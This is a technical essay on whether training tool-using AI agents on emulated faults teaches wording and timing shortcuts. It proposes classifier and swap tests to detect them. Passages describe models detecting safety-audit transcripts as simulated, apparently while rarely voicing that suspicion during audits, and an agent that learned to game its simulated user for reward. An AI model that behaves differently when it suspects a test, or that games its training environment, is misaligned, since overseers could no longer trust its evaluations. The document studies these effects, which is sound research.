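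An agent could learn from this to treat replies written as sentences as failures and structured data as successes. Many live services return both in the same structure. A reply such as `{"status": "failed", "fare_id": "F-381"}` has the layout of a success, and an agent that relies on layout may tell the user that the flight is booked.

Length can mislead in the same way. If errors in training are short and successes are long, a model that relies on length would treat an empty list as an error, even when a flight search correctly returns one because there are no flights that day. It would also treat a long web page reporting that the server is down as a success.

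A model can usually tell from layout only that a call failed, not how to recover. But if all the failures in training have the same remedy, noticing a failure is enough to pick the right action. A layout difference that does little harm in a varied set of faults can therefore become a strong cue in a set of only invalid calls.

Kraishan's results suggest that current agents are much more likely to treat a reply as a problem when it contains a visible error. They did so in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of checks where nothing was wrong. Relative to that baseline, explicit errors raised the rate by 64.5 points and wrong values by 32. A language model coded these outcomes and agreed with a human on 85.9% of the cases both coded.

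Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel more than to the content of a reply. But the difference doesn't have to come from a learned shortcut. The program altered numbers by 20 to 60%, and an agent often has no way to tell that a fare of $240 should have been $180. The study also provides no evidence that training on emulated faults caused the behaviour.

### Classifiers that see only part of a fault

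Developers can check for cues before they train an agent. They train a simple classifier to predict the right action from part of each fault, excluding the fault content. If the classifier does better than guessing, that part contains a cue.

Researchers used this idea earlier in natural-language inference, where a system decides whether the second of two sentences, called the hypothesis, follows from the first. In 2018, Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. tested classifiers that read only the hypothesis. The correct answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so a classifier that never sees the first sentence should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the people who wrote the hypotheses must have left clues in their wording.

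Emulated faults suit this test well because the developer can choose the fault before the emulator words it. The right action is then known without anyone having to label the message. Different inputs test for different cues:

| What the classifier reads | What the developer leaves out | Cue it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words and stock phrases | Codes, names and any words that state the cause | Fixed phrasing |
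| Sentences that give advice | The description of the failure | Dependence of the action on hints |
| Step number and count of earlier faults | The whole reply | Predictable timing |
| Name of the failed tool | The whole reply | Faults tied to particular tools |
| Length, punctuation and data format | All the words | Layout |

Suppose 60% of the training faults are transient and the rest are permanent. The schedule places 80% of the transient faults at step 2 and the others at step 5. It places 25% of the permanent faults at step 2 and 75% at step 5. A classifier given only the step number will predict a retry at step 2 and an alternative at step 5. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 78%.

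The right baseline for the classifier's 78% accuracy is the best constant guess. Always predicting a retry gives 60%, so timing adds 18 points. On a test set of 200 faults, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance can't explain the gain. If 78% of the faults had been transient, the same accuracy would have been no better than the constant guess.

Wording is harder to test than timing because it isn't always clear which words belong to the fault content. "Timed out" describes the cause, so the developer should remove it, but "unfortunately" doesn't and can stay. "Please try again" is somewhere in between. If too many informative words remain, the classifier will do well for legitimate reasons, and the developer may mistake fault content for a cue.

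To help settle this, the developer can train the classifier on the emulator's messages and test it on live replies to the same kinds of fault. In the earlier example of "please try again shortly", the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the phrase would drop from 95% on emulated faults to 50% on live ones. A classifier that relies on genuine fault content, or on a convention that live services also use, would keep most of its accuracy.

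Emulators repeat messages, so a random split of the data can put nearly identical ones in the training and test sets, letting the classifier succeed by memorising whole messages. Holding out all the faults for some tools gives a better test of whether a phrase works as a general cue. For timing, the developer should hold out whole tasks, unless the aim is to test whether an agent could memorise a task's schedule.

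A negative result depends on the classifier. One that only counts words won't detect that "again" predicts a retry only when it appears in the last sentence, but a language-model agent might. Developers can repeat the test with a small fine-tuned language model, though even a negative result from that test can't prove that a set of faults has no cues.

The same reasoning applies to entire recovery strategies. In Suresh Babu and Agrawal's main benchmark, a strategy that repeated failed calls without working out what went wrong completed 94.5% of tasks, while one that diagnosed each failure and chose a matching response completed 98.8%. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the figures were 85.3% and 94.0%. A training environment may therefore reward diagnosis very little when retries are plentiful. Some tasks may have needed no recovery, so these figures don't measure how often a blind retry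 fixes a fault.

### Identifying the model that wrote a reply

Another classifier predicts which language model wrote a reply. Sun and colleagues applied this approach to general text in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025). Error messages are harder to attribute because they are so short, and a classifier may need many messages from one source to identify what wrote them.

A recognisable style isn't necessarily a cue. If one emulator writes every reply in training, its style is the same for transient and permanent faults and can't help the agent choose between them. The style becomes useful only when the source of a reply is related to the right action. In symbols, the source is harmless if

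P(right action | source) = P(right action)

for every source in the training run.

Mixed systems can easily break this condition. With ADK, a developer might use a fixed message for timeouts and let a language model write the not-found errors. An agent could then decide whether to retry just by telling the template from the model's prose. The classifier would detect the difference in style, and a count of actions by source would show that the source predicts whether to retry.

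CM2 could carry a different cue because it mixes recorded and model-written replies. If the two kinds differ in style, an agent could tell from a reply whether its call appears in the recorded dialogue, and use that to decide whether to change course even when the reply reports no error. Live tools don't reveal whether a call matches a reference solution.

### Asking a model which transcript is real

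Language models can also judge realism directly. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool that tests models for harmful behaviour. In a Petri audit, one language model plays the user and writes any tool replies, while the model under test responds. The researchers showed another copy of the tested model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to rank them by realism.

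The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks the simulated transcript as more realistic. If the two transcripts were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried to improve the audits by having a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated message and choose the most realistic version.

| Model | Win rate, standard audits | Win rate, refined audits |
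|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These models nearly always spotted the standard audits, but they had another clue besides the tools' replies, since many audits involve dramatic situations that are rare in normal use. To remove this difference, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the opening request from each of 50 real coding sessions, had Petri simulate what followed, and compared the result with the original session. They also tried running the tested model in the same coding program its users have, so that its instructions and tool definitions were authentic.

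The simulations were still easy to recognise. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique alone raised the win rate to 20%. Each session had one user message, copied from the real transcript, and everything after it came from the agent and its tools. Simulated tool replies are therefore a likely source of the remaining difference, although the agent's reactions to them also appear in the transcript. The comparison doesn't separate error messages from successful replies.

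An appendix to the paper gives a prompt for judging tool replies one at a time. The judge receives the conversation so far, the next reply, and the information that about half the replies in the pool are simulated, then returns a score between 0 and 1. A developer could use this prompt on matched pairs of live and emulated faults. It needs a small correction first, because the score is supposed to be the likelihood that the reply is simulated, but the prompt defines 1 as certainly real.

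The choice of judge makes a large difference. In a separate set of audits, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked the simulated transcript as more realistic than the real one 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. A developer who used only Haiku as the judge would have missed differences that the other two models usually detected.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that win rates changed, especially for Opus 4.7, when they moved the system prompt and tool definitions from after the conversation to before it. Their measure can also produce inconsistent rankings. When they averaged results for Opus 4.7 across several setups, audits inside the real coding program won 59.2% of direct comparisons with standard audits. Against real sessions, however, they won 13.6% of comparisons, while standard audits won 15.8%. Realism may have several aspects that don't add up to a single score.

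A realism judge has two further weaknesses for finding cues. It separates simulated replies from real ones, whereas a cue has to separate faults that need different actions. Also, a judge that gets only a prompt flags what it already associates with simulated replies, while an agent rewarded over thousands of training trajectories may learn a regularity that no judge would flag. A trained classifier is closer to the agent's situation.

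### Detectable cues that an agent may not use

A classifier may detect a cue that has no effect on the agent. The classifier predicts the action from the cue alone, while the agent can also use the fault content and its prior knowledge. An agent that can already handle a 503 code may retry correctly from the start. In GRPO, when all attempts in a group earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, so those attempts don't train the agent to rely on the phrase that came with the code.

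Ahlqvist and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model can detect and what it does. When asked to compare transcripts, GPT-5.5 picked out the standard audits 99% of the time, but during the audits it very rarely said that it suspected a test. They treat such remarks as a lower bound on a model's awareness and the comparison as something closer to an upper bound. Neither measures whether the awareness affects the model's actions.

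A change in behaviour isn't conclusive either. With the refined audits, Sonnet 4.6's behaviour was more concerning and GPT-5.5's was less so. But the refinement also made the audits longer and their harmful requests less blunt, and Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute much of the change to how each model responds to that different material. To test a cue in a tool fault, a tester would have to change only that cue and observe the agent's next action.

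## Whether training turns a cue into a shortcut

Emulated faults can contain many cues and still produce a capable agent. The argument that the cues will do harm has four premises:

1. The agent can see the cue.
2. The cue predicts the rewarded action at least as well as the fault content does.
3. Training does not favour the fault content over the cue.
4. In deployment, the cue is absent or means something else.

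If all four premises are true, an agent can earn as much reward from the cue as from the fault content, and then fail with live tools. But it could also learn to use both, or learn the content first because the content is easier to learn, and the premises don't establish which outcome is more likely.

No published experiment seems to have trained agents on emulated tool faults and then checked whether they respond to the fault or to its wording. One reason may be that developers often test agents in the kind of environment they trained them in. PhGPO, the pheromone method of Li and colleagues, uses emulated tools for both training and evaluation, so an agent that had learned only the emulator's patterns would still score well. The closest evidence for shortcut learning comes from work on misleading tags in questions, errors planted in reasoning, and simulated users. The evidence against it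 comes from two systems whose agents improved after training on emulated errors.

### Loss masking and cleaned-up replies

When a tool's words are masked from the loss, they stay in the agent's context, so the agent can still see the cue and the cue can still influence its actions. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted errors in worked solutions, masked the errors from the loss, and trained models to announce and correct them. They left the errors visible so that the models could learn what errors look like. One model then announced 100% of the planted errors in a multiplication test.

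Developers can keep an agent from learning some cues by removing them before it reads the reply. PhGPO's software, for example, strips common explanatory prefixes and formatting marks from the emulator's output. This works for cues that developers know about and can delete without deleting part of the fault. It doesn't work for the order in which faults occur, or for a sentence of advice that also contains part of the fault.

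### How well a cue can predict the right action

An agent that understood every fault perfectly would always choose the right action, where one exists, so following a cue could at best work as well as using the fault content. A cue can work better only if the agent misreads the replies or if the replies describe some faults badly, as in the invented example of the phrase and the error codes.

A language model may vary its incidental phrases too much for any of them to be so reliable, but this is less likely for features that the developer's instructions build in. For example, in Fission-GRPO, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, the error simulator's prompt includes a statement that the agent's call has already failed, and instructions not to judge whether the call was correct and to write a short message starting with "ERROR:". The four priority types of error in the prompt are all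 the agent's own mistakes: steps in the wrong order, invented parameters, badly formed arguments and broken business rules. As with Tang and colleagues' emulator, the prefix therefore predicts that the agent should do something different, however much the rest of the message varies.

An error message's wording may be even more closely connected to the agent's next action if one model writes both. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan et al., 2025) describes Simia, which has a language model write an entire trajectory in a single pass, including the user's requests, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. An error message written this way could hint at the recovery that follows, and an agent fine-tuned on the trajectory could learn that connection.

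*PALADIN* (2025) creates failures and recoveries in separate steps. It inserts failures into existing trajectories, cuts each trajectory at the failure, and has GPT-5 write the recovery. This produced more than 50,000 trajectories. The paper also compiles a dictionary of over 55 example failures with matching recovery strategies. If each type of failure nearly always has the same message and the same strategy, an agent could memorise the pairs. Whether that would be a shortcut depends on how closely the messages match those of live services.

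### What the agent already knows about errors

Language models train on technical documentation before agent training, so they may already have learned that a 503 error is usually temporary. This prior learning is an objection to the premise that training doesn't favour the fault content. Reinforcement learning also leaves correct behaviour mostly unchanged. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the agent retries after a certain fault, and the agent makes a group of eight attempts per task, as in Fission-GRPO. An agent that is right 99% of the time gets all eight right in 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of groups. Every attempt in those groups earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing about the wording from them.

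However, agents don't always act on what they presumably know. Most of the open models that Woo and colleagues tested usually failed to repeat a call after a transient error, and one never repeated it. At a retry rate of 37%, the upper limit for those models, all eight attempts would make the same choice in only about 2.5% of groups (0.37⁸ + 0.63⁸). Training on any of the other groups would make a retry more likely in a context that contains both the error code and the emulator's phrasing, and the update wouldn't distinguish between them.

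Prior knowledge can also make a cue more attractive. In the experiment with misleading tags, Yang and colleagues trained agents on 500 factual questions, which suit a web search, and 500 maths problems, which suit a Python interpreter. In each training run they attached one cue to every question of one kind. The cue and the subject of the question therefore predicted the right tool equally well. To see which one the agent followed, they put the cue on maths problems and measured how much more often it searched the web:

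| Cue on factual questions in training | Increase in searches, problems from the training source | Increase in searches, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| A tag resembling a web-index reference | 19.9 points | 39.2 points |
| A tag reading "REFERENCE" | 7.7 points | 20.1 points |
| An instruction to put the answer inside tags | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |

For agents trained without a cue, adding the same text changed the search rate by less than two points. Reinforcement learning had therefore created a shortcut even though the cue was no more predictive than the content. The shortcut was only partial, since even the agent with the largest increase skipped the search on most tagged problems.

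Not every cue had this effect. When the maths problems carried cues that suggest programming, the agents made few extra Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agents never learned the maths task. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% over 30 training steps, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. If the same holds for tool faults, an agent that quickly learns to recover from emulated faults may be more likely to learn a shortcut than one that learns little.

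The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming cues attached to factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, although the agents learned that task well. "Please try again shortly" suggests a retry, much as a web-index tag suggests a search, so an agent may pick it up more readily than an arbitrary pattern, such as the step at which faults occur.

Rewarding individual decisions can also make training favour the content. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The increase in searches fell to 0.3 points or less for all three cues, and overall accuracy did not drop. A developer could reward recovery steps in the same way, since whoever chose the emulated fault usually knows the right response. The judge would need to see the fault itself, because if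 it saw only the emulator's message, it might rely on the same phrase as the agent.

### Errors planted in arithmetic and Sudoku

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest example of a skill that works on artificial errors but fails on natural ones. The errors they studied were wrong steps in a model's reasoning, not tool faults. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 families, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

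For each model and task, one version trained only on correct solutions and another trained on a mixture in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% had one to four errors planted at random positions. Each planted error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step.

To make the planted errors realistic, they inspected the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions, then wrote a program to imitate those mistakes. In multiplication, for example, half the errors planted in addition steps involved a wrongly carried digit. To check the imitation, they took 100 faulty multiplication solutions from each model and had the program generate 10,000 candidate errors at the point of the first mistake. The program reproduced the exact mistake at least once in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2. They did not report this check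 for Sudoku.

In the main test, the model trained on planted errors had to continue a partial solution that ended with a mistake. The mistake was either planted or natural. Natural mistakes came from the version of the model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
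| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Qwen2.5 still recognised most natural errors in multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the wrong step a quarter of the time. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it raised accuracy by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, but not at all for gemma-3. Sampling the models' answers more randomly, or giving the correction steps more weight in training, did not close the gap between planted and natural errors.

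The coverage figures make it unlikely that the models had never seen such errors in multiplication, but they don't show what the models had learned. The models may have learned a shortcut, which is to announce steps that look out of place. A planted error interrupts the solution at a random point and may look out of place, whereas a natural error is what a similar model would write at that point. A model using this shortcut would catch the planted error and miss the natural one.

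Another possibility is that natural errors occur where the calculation is hard, so they are also hard to check. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku partly to test this, because checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one. Recognition still collapsed, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. They conclude that the planted and natural errors differed in ways that depended on context, but they don't identify the exact mechanism.

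Unlike these errors, most tool faults come from outside the model and produce an explicit signal. The closest parallel is a silent fault, where a tool returns data that looks valid but is incomplete or wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* traces invented answers to agents that accept such data when they first receive it, before any retry. Wu and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may teach self-correction better because the model practises on its own mistakes. An agent trained this way against an emulator does make its own mistakes, but the tool's replies to them are still artificial.

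Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. The models often openly acknowledged that they were making a mistake, or wrote implausible errors. Wu and colleagues give no counts for these early experiments, and think that well-chosen examples in the prompt might solve the problem. An emulator that did the same might describe a timeout as simulated, giving the agent a cue that no live service provides.

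### An agent that adapted to one simulated user

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent can adapt too closely to a language model it trains with. The language model played the user while the tools worked on a live database, so the experiment involved no emulated tool faults. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, as many tool-using agents are.

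They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same kind of customer-service task, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user at a temperature of 0.1 in one run and 1.0 in the other. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. At 0.1, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so similar situations produce similar replies. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, where an agent serves the simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in some tests and GPT-4.1 in others.

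| Temperature of the training user | Reward in training | Score with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Score with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Higher, and rose faster | Stable | Rose, then fell |
| 1.0 | Lower | Stable | Stable or rising, and eventually higher |

The fall was clearest in the shop tasks, where the score with GPT-4.1 peaked at around training steps 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, while the score with DeepSeek-V3.2 held up. A developer who tested only with the training user would have missed the drop, and one who chose between the two agents by training reward would have picked the worse agent.

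Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions so that DeepSeek-V3.2 would give favourable answers. The results fit that explanation. GPT-4.1 can't simply have been a harder user to work with, because the agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 kept doing well with it. But the scores don't show what the agent had learned. A low temperature reduces variety in what the user says as well as in how it is worded, so the agent may have met fewer situations in training and been unprepared for some that GPT-4.1 created.

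The training algorithm did not stop the decline. Zeng and colleagues masked the user's and tools' words from the loss in their main training runs. If they did the same here, masking did not prevent the problem. Their method also scores individual steps and penalizes any step that moves the database further from its target. The penalty wouldn't help much with pointless retries, because a failed call usually leaves the database unchanged.

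An agent trained against a tool emulator could adapt in a similar way, for example by sending vague calls that its emulator tends to complete. It has less opportunity to do so than an agent talking to a user, because a tool call's fixed format leaves little room for persuasive phrasing. How far the result applies to faults depends on how much an emulator's replies vary with the agent's wording, which Zeng and colleagues had no reason to measure.

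### Whether live tools lack the cue

Even a strong shortcut does little damage if the cue keeps its meaning in deployment. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* argues against relying on simulated tools for research on recovery, saying that canned error messages don't reproduce the specific content of real faults, such as an operating system's permission error or a locked database. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) similarly treats the move to live tools as a sim-to-real problem, the term roboticists use for moving a controller from a simulation to a machine.

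But the agent doesn't always see the live service's original error message. Woo and colleagues surveyed the software that sits between agents and tools, and found several products that add advice to errors. Google's ADK has a plugin that retries a failed call up to three times and includes guidance for the agent. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a similar library, turns a tool's failure into a message that the developer can customise. An agent trained on helpful emulated errors may therefore also see helpful errors in deployment.

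Woo and colleagues tested advice of this kind with a layer that detects a failed call, restates the error in a new user message and adds a sentence of guidance, for example that the failure is temporary and a retry should succeed. The layer raised success on the explicit errors in ToolMaze by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, which include silent corruption.

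A developer could go further and rewrite live errors in the emulator's style, so that the cue also exists in deployment. But an emulator's advice is reliable partly because the developer chose the fault. Software in front of a live service has to infer the fault from the reply, and sometimes it will be wrong or have nothing to infer it from. An agent that had learned to trust the advice without reading the error would still follow it in those cases.

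A missing cue may also do less harm than a misleading one. If "please try again shortly" never appears, an agent that learned something about both the phrase and the error code can still use the code, but if the phrase appears with a permanent fault, it conflicts with the code. The agents in Yang and colleagues' experiment rarely searched the web for untagged maths problems, and made mistakes mainly when the tag appeared where it didn't belong.

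### Fission-GRPO's emulated errors

Fission-GRPO provides good evidence that training on emulated errors can help with errors from other sources, which it shouldn't do if emulated errors taught only shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues first let an agent attempt a task several times, as in ordinary GRPO. When an attempt contains a wrong call, a program reports any formatting mistake, and the error simulator writes a message for other mistakes. The agent then makes several new attempts from that point, which the algorithm compares with each other. The agent therefore gets practice recovering from mistakes it currently makes, which a fixed set of recorded errors can't provide.

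Zhang and colleagues tested the agents on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and on two generations of TAU-Bench, the family of customer-service tests that includes τ²-Bench. The error messages in these tests come from the benchmarks, not from the error simulator. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Fission-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
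| BFCL v4 Multi-Turn | 28.75% | 42.75% | 46.75% |
| TAU-Bench, shop | 35.7% | 39.1% | 51.3% |
| TAU-Bench, airline | 23.2% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| τ²-Bench, shop | 29.8% | 28.1% | 36.8% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 28.0% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| τ²-Bench, phone company | 40.0% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

Fission-GRPO beat ordinary GRPO on every test, although another variant of GRPO did even better on the shop and airline tasks in τ²-Bench. On BFCL, most of the improvement came after errors. The share of tasks that the agent completed after at least one error rose by 5.7 points on average, while success without any error rose by 1.75 points.

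Extra training updates did not explain Fission-GRPO's gain over GRPO. Fission-GRPO still scored higher when both methods had the same number of updates, with 46.75% against 41.75% at 432 updates and 46.12% against 43.75% at 312.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replacing the simulator with one fixed message, which said that the call had failed and listed the things to check. Qwen3-8B scored 44.00%, between ordinary GRPO and the full method. The order was the same for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. An agent that only learned to change its call after "ERROR:" could have learned that equally well from the fixed message, so the specific messages must have contributed something else. They may have taught the agent to read errors, or helped more of its practice attempts succeed, which would give the algorithm more good attempts to reinforce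 and improve tool use in general.

The error simulator that wrote the specific messages also receives the correct call along with the agent's wrong one, so it can point to the difference. Zhang and colleagues instructed it not to reveal the answer, and two people judged 96% of 100 sampled messages to be free of leaks. That rating depends on what counts as a leak. The paper's example of an acceptable message, "parameter status expects value OPEN", names the value the agent needs. A live service might return the same message if only one value were valid, but it couldn't if several were valid and the right one depended on the user's request.

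If the agents had come to depend on such help, they should have struggled with the benchmarks' own errors, but overall they didn't. In one published example, a search failed because an earlier step had moved the file. The agent trained with ordinary GRPO guessed a path and then invented a parameter. The Fission-GRPO agent used another tool to find the file, then completed the search. This looks like recovery skill, because the only clue was a message that no such file existed, but it is a single example.

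An important limitation of the tests is that an agent would do well in both training and testing if it always tried something different after an error. Training presented only faults that the agent had caused, and the published examples from BFCL are of the same kind, such as a folder that already exists or a file that is no longer there. Detecting this shortcut would require tests with transient faults, after which the agent should repeat the same call. The error simulator's training examples also came from error logs, and its prompt includes examples labelled as real errors, so its messages may resemble the benchmarks' more closely than a typical emulator's would.

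### Simia's comparisons with real environments

Simia compares training on real and emulated environments more directly. One experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on equal numbers of trajectories from each. The emulated trajectories worked about as well as the real ones on OfficeBench, a test of office work across several applications, and on AgentBench, which includes web shopping and operating-system tasks. They worked better on τ²-Bench. Emulated trajectories are also easy to produce in large numbers. With 90,000 of them, the model averaged 40.1% on the shop and airline tasks, compared with 30.4% after training on the original 5,000.

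The developers then trained the same model further with reinforcement learning on office tasks, using either the real environment or OpenAI's o4-mini as the emulator:

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Further training, real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Further training, emulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

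Li and colleagues attribute the better result partly to the emulator's error messages. In their example, the real environment returns a short, fixed failure message, while the emulator returns an explanation that the requested time overlaps with a lunch break. The agent then adjusts its plan and succeeds. If the agent had learned to depend on such explanations, it should have done worse in a test without them, but it did better than the agent trained with the short messages.

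That is a problem for the view that helpful errors create dependence, but the evidence is weak. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 51 tasks with two applications, and if that is right, the agents' scores on it differ by only two tasks. The reward may also have differed, because in the emulated environment o4-mini both wrote the replies and judged success. Finally, the scores cover whole tasks, many of which may have involved no fault, so an agent could score higher by getting better at office work in general while its handling of faults stayed the same or got worse.

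Li and colleagues also compared two models as writers of training trajectories. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 trajectories from o4-mini or 15,000 from GPT-5:

| Test | Trained on o4-mini's trajectories | Trained on GPT-5's trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench, two applications | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Web shopping | 69.2% | 65.9% |
| Web navigation | 23% | 28% |
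| τ²-Bench, shop | 28.7% | 40.2% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 20% | 30% |

The choice of writer model made little difference on some tests and a difference of 10 points or more on τ²-Bench. GPT-5 may have followed the shop's and airline's rules more accurately, or written a better range of tasks, so the gap may have nothing to do with style. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simulation may introduce biases that differ from real deployments. Their comparison can't detect a shortcut of this kind, because neither agent had to handle the same faults in the other model's wording.

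## How to test whether an agent relies on a cue

To tell whether an agent has learned a shortcut or a recovery skill, a tester has to change the replies and observe the agent's next action. A small change, such as rewording one phrase, lets the tester identify what caused a difference in behaviour, and a large change, such as using a new emulator, can reveal cues that nobody suspected.

### The swap test

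The swap test crosses fault content with wording. For the booking agent, the fault is either an overloaded server, which is transient, or a fare that no longer exists, which is permanent. The message either includes "please try again shortly" or doesn't. The tester presents all four combinations at the same point in the same tasks and counts how often the agent repeats its call. These retry rates are invented:

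| Fault and wording | Skilled agent | Shortcut agent |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, with the phrase | 91% | 93% |
| Transient, without the phrase | 89% | 12% |
| Permanent, with the phrase | 8% | 88% |
| Permanent, without the phrase | 10% | 7% |

The content effect is the difference between transient and permanent faults, averaged over the two wordings. For the skilled agent, it is ((91 − 8) + (89 − 10)) / 2 = 81 points. The wording effect is the difference the phrase makes, averaged over the two faults. For the skilled agent, it is ((91 − 89) + (8 − 10)) / 2 = 0 points. The shortcut agent has a content effect of 5 points and a wording effect of 81 points.

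If the phrase nearly always accompanied transient faults in training, the agent mostly encountered the combinations in the top and bottom rows. The two agents behave almost identically on those combinations, so only the unusual ones distinguish them.

A tester should look at the wording effect for each fault separately as well as the average, because opposite effects can cancel out. If the phrase raised an agent's retry rate by 30 points after transient faults and lowered it by 30 points after permanent ones, the average effect would be zero even though the phrase changed the agent's behavior.

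If only the phrase changes and the wording effect is too large to be chance, the phrase influenced the agent. To find out whether training caused this, the tester should run the same test on the agent as it was before training and, if possible, on a control agent trained on the same faults with the phrase added at random. Yang and colleagues made similar comparisons in their experiment with misleading tags.

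A tester can keep everything except the reply the same by borrowing a method from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They tested whether a fresh look at the room helps agents that receive outdated information during household tasks in a text game. They ran each task to a chosen point, then continued it twice from the same state, once with the fresh look and once without. For a swap test, the tester would save the state just after the agent's tool call and continue from it four times, each with a different reply.

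The tester should score the agent's first response to the reply, at what Woo and colleagues call the decision step. The outcome of a whole episode depends on many later choices and varies more. Kraishan found that two runs agreed only 63.3% of the time even without a fault.

The swap test can wrongly suggest that an agent relies on a stylistic cue if the phrase also gives relevant information about the fault. "Please try again shortly" is advice, and an agent that reads it beside a vague error has some reason to retry. The message should therefore make clear that the fault is permanent, and the tester should repeat the test with a phrase that is irrelevant to whether to retry, such as "It looks like". Adding a phrase also makes the message longer, so the version without it needs a neutral sentence of similar length.

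The order in which a tester lists the possible actions can also affect the agent's decision. When Liu and colleagues left it unclear what a status lookup would guarantee, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 points less often if retrying was listed first. A tester can avoid this by letting the agent act freely or by varying the order.

The test misses any cue that the tester doesn't think to include, and one example of a cue may not represent the rest. In the experiment where the label of an invalid key misled GPT-5.6 Luna, Liu and colleagues tried three more labels of each type. Luna reused the valid key in 27 of 120 decisions with labels like "Candidate recovery key" and in 113 of 120 with labels like "Alternative key string", so the effect didn't depend on one particular pair of labels.

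### How many episodes a swap test needs

Each pair consists of two continuations of the same episode, one with the phrase and one without. Suppose the phrase makes the agent retry in 15% of pairs where it otherwise wouldn't, and stops it from retrying in 5%. The effect, δ, is the difference between these shares, 10 points. The share of pairs in which the two actions differ, d, is their sum, 20%. A standard approximation for the number of pairs is

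n ≈ 7.85 × d / δ²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The required n is 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.10² = 157 pairs, or 314 episodes. If the phrase only pushed the agent towards retrying, never away from it, d would be 10% and 79 pairs would be enough.

A d of about 20% is realistic, because agents choose partly at random. If an agent retries 90% of the time whatever the wording, its choices in two independent runs will differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs. If it retries half the time, they will differ in 50% of pairs, and the tester will need about 393 pairs. The required number of pairs is for one phrase and one kind of fault, so measuring the effect separately for transient and permanent faults takes twice as many. The pairs should also come from many tools and tasks, since repeated tests on one tool are weak evidence about the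 others.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested whether adding a warning to a tool's reply helps agents recover from silent failures. Across 80 pairs, the warning raised one model's completed tasks from 5 to 20. It improved the outcome in 17 pairs and worsened it in two, a split that would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Eighty pairs were enough to detect this effect of almost 19 points, but with a d of 20%, they give only about an even chance of detecting a 10-point effect. The main experiment, with 320 pairs across four other models, found a gain of 17.2 points, with a 95% interval from 11.25 to 23.44.

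### Normal replies that look like faults

Every reply in the swap test reports a fault, so the test can't show whether wording alone makes an agent believe something went wrong. For that, the tester needs sham faults, which are normal replies in fault-like wording. For example, a booking tool might return "Unfortunately, window seats have sold out. Your booking is confirmed in an aisle seat, reference K7Q2." The call worked, so the agent should tell the user about the booking and not book again.

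Some sham faults occur naturally. Suppose a user asks for the last line of a server's log, and the tool correctly returns "ERROR: disk almost full". The agent should report the line. Zhang and colleagues' error simulator also starts every message with "ERROR:". An agent that had learned to change its call after that prefix would request the log again with different arguments.

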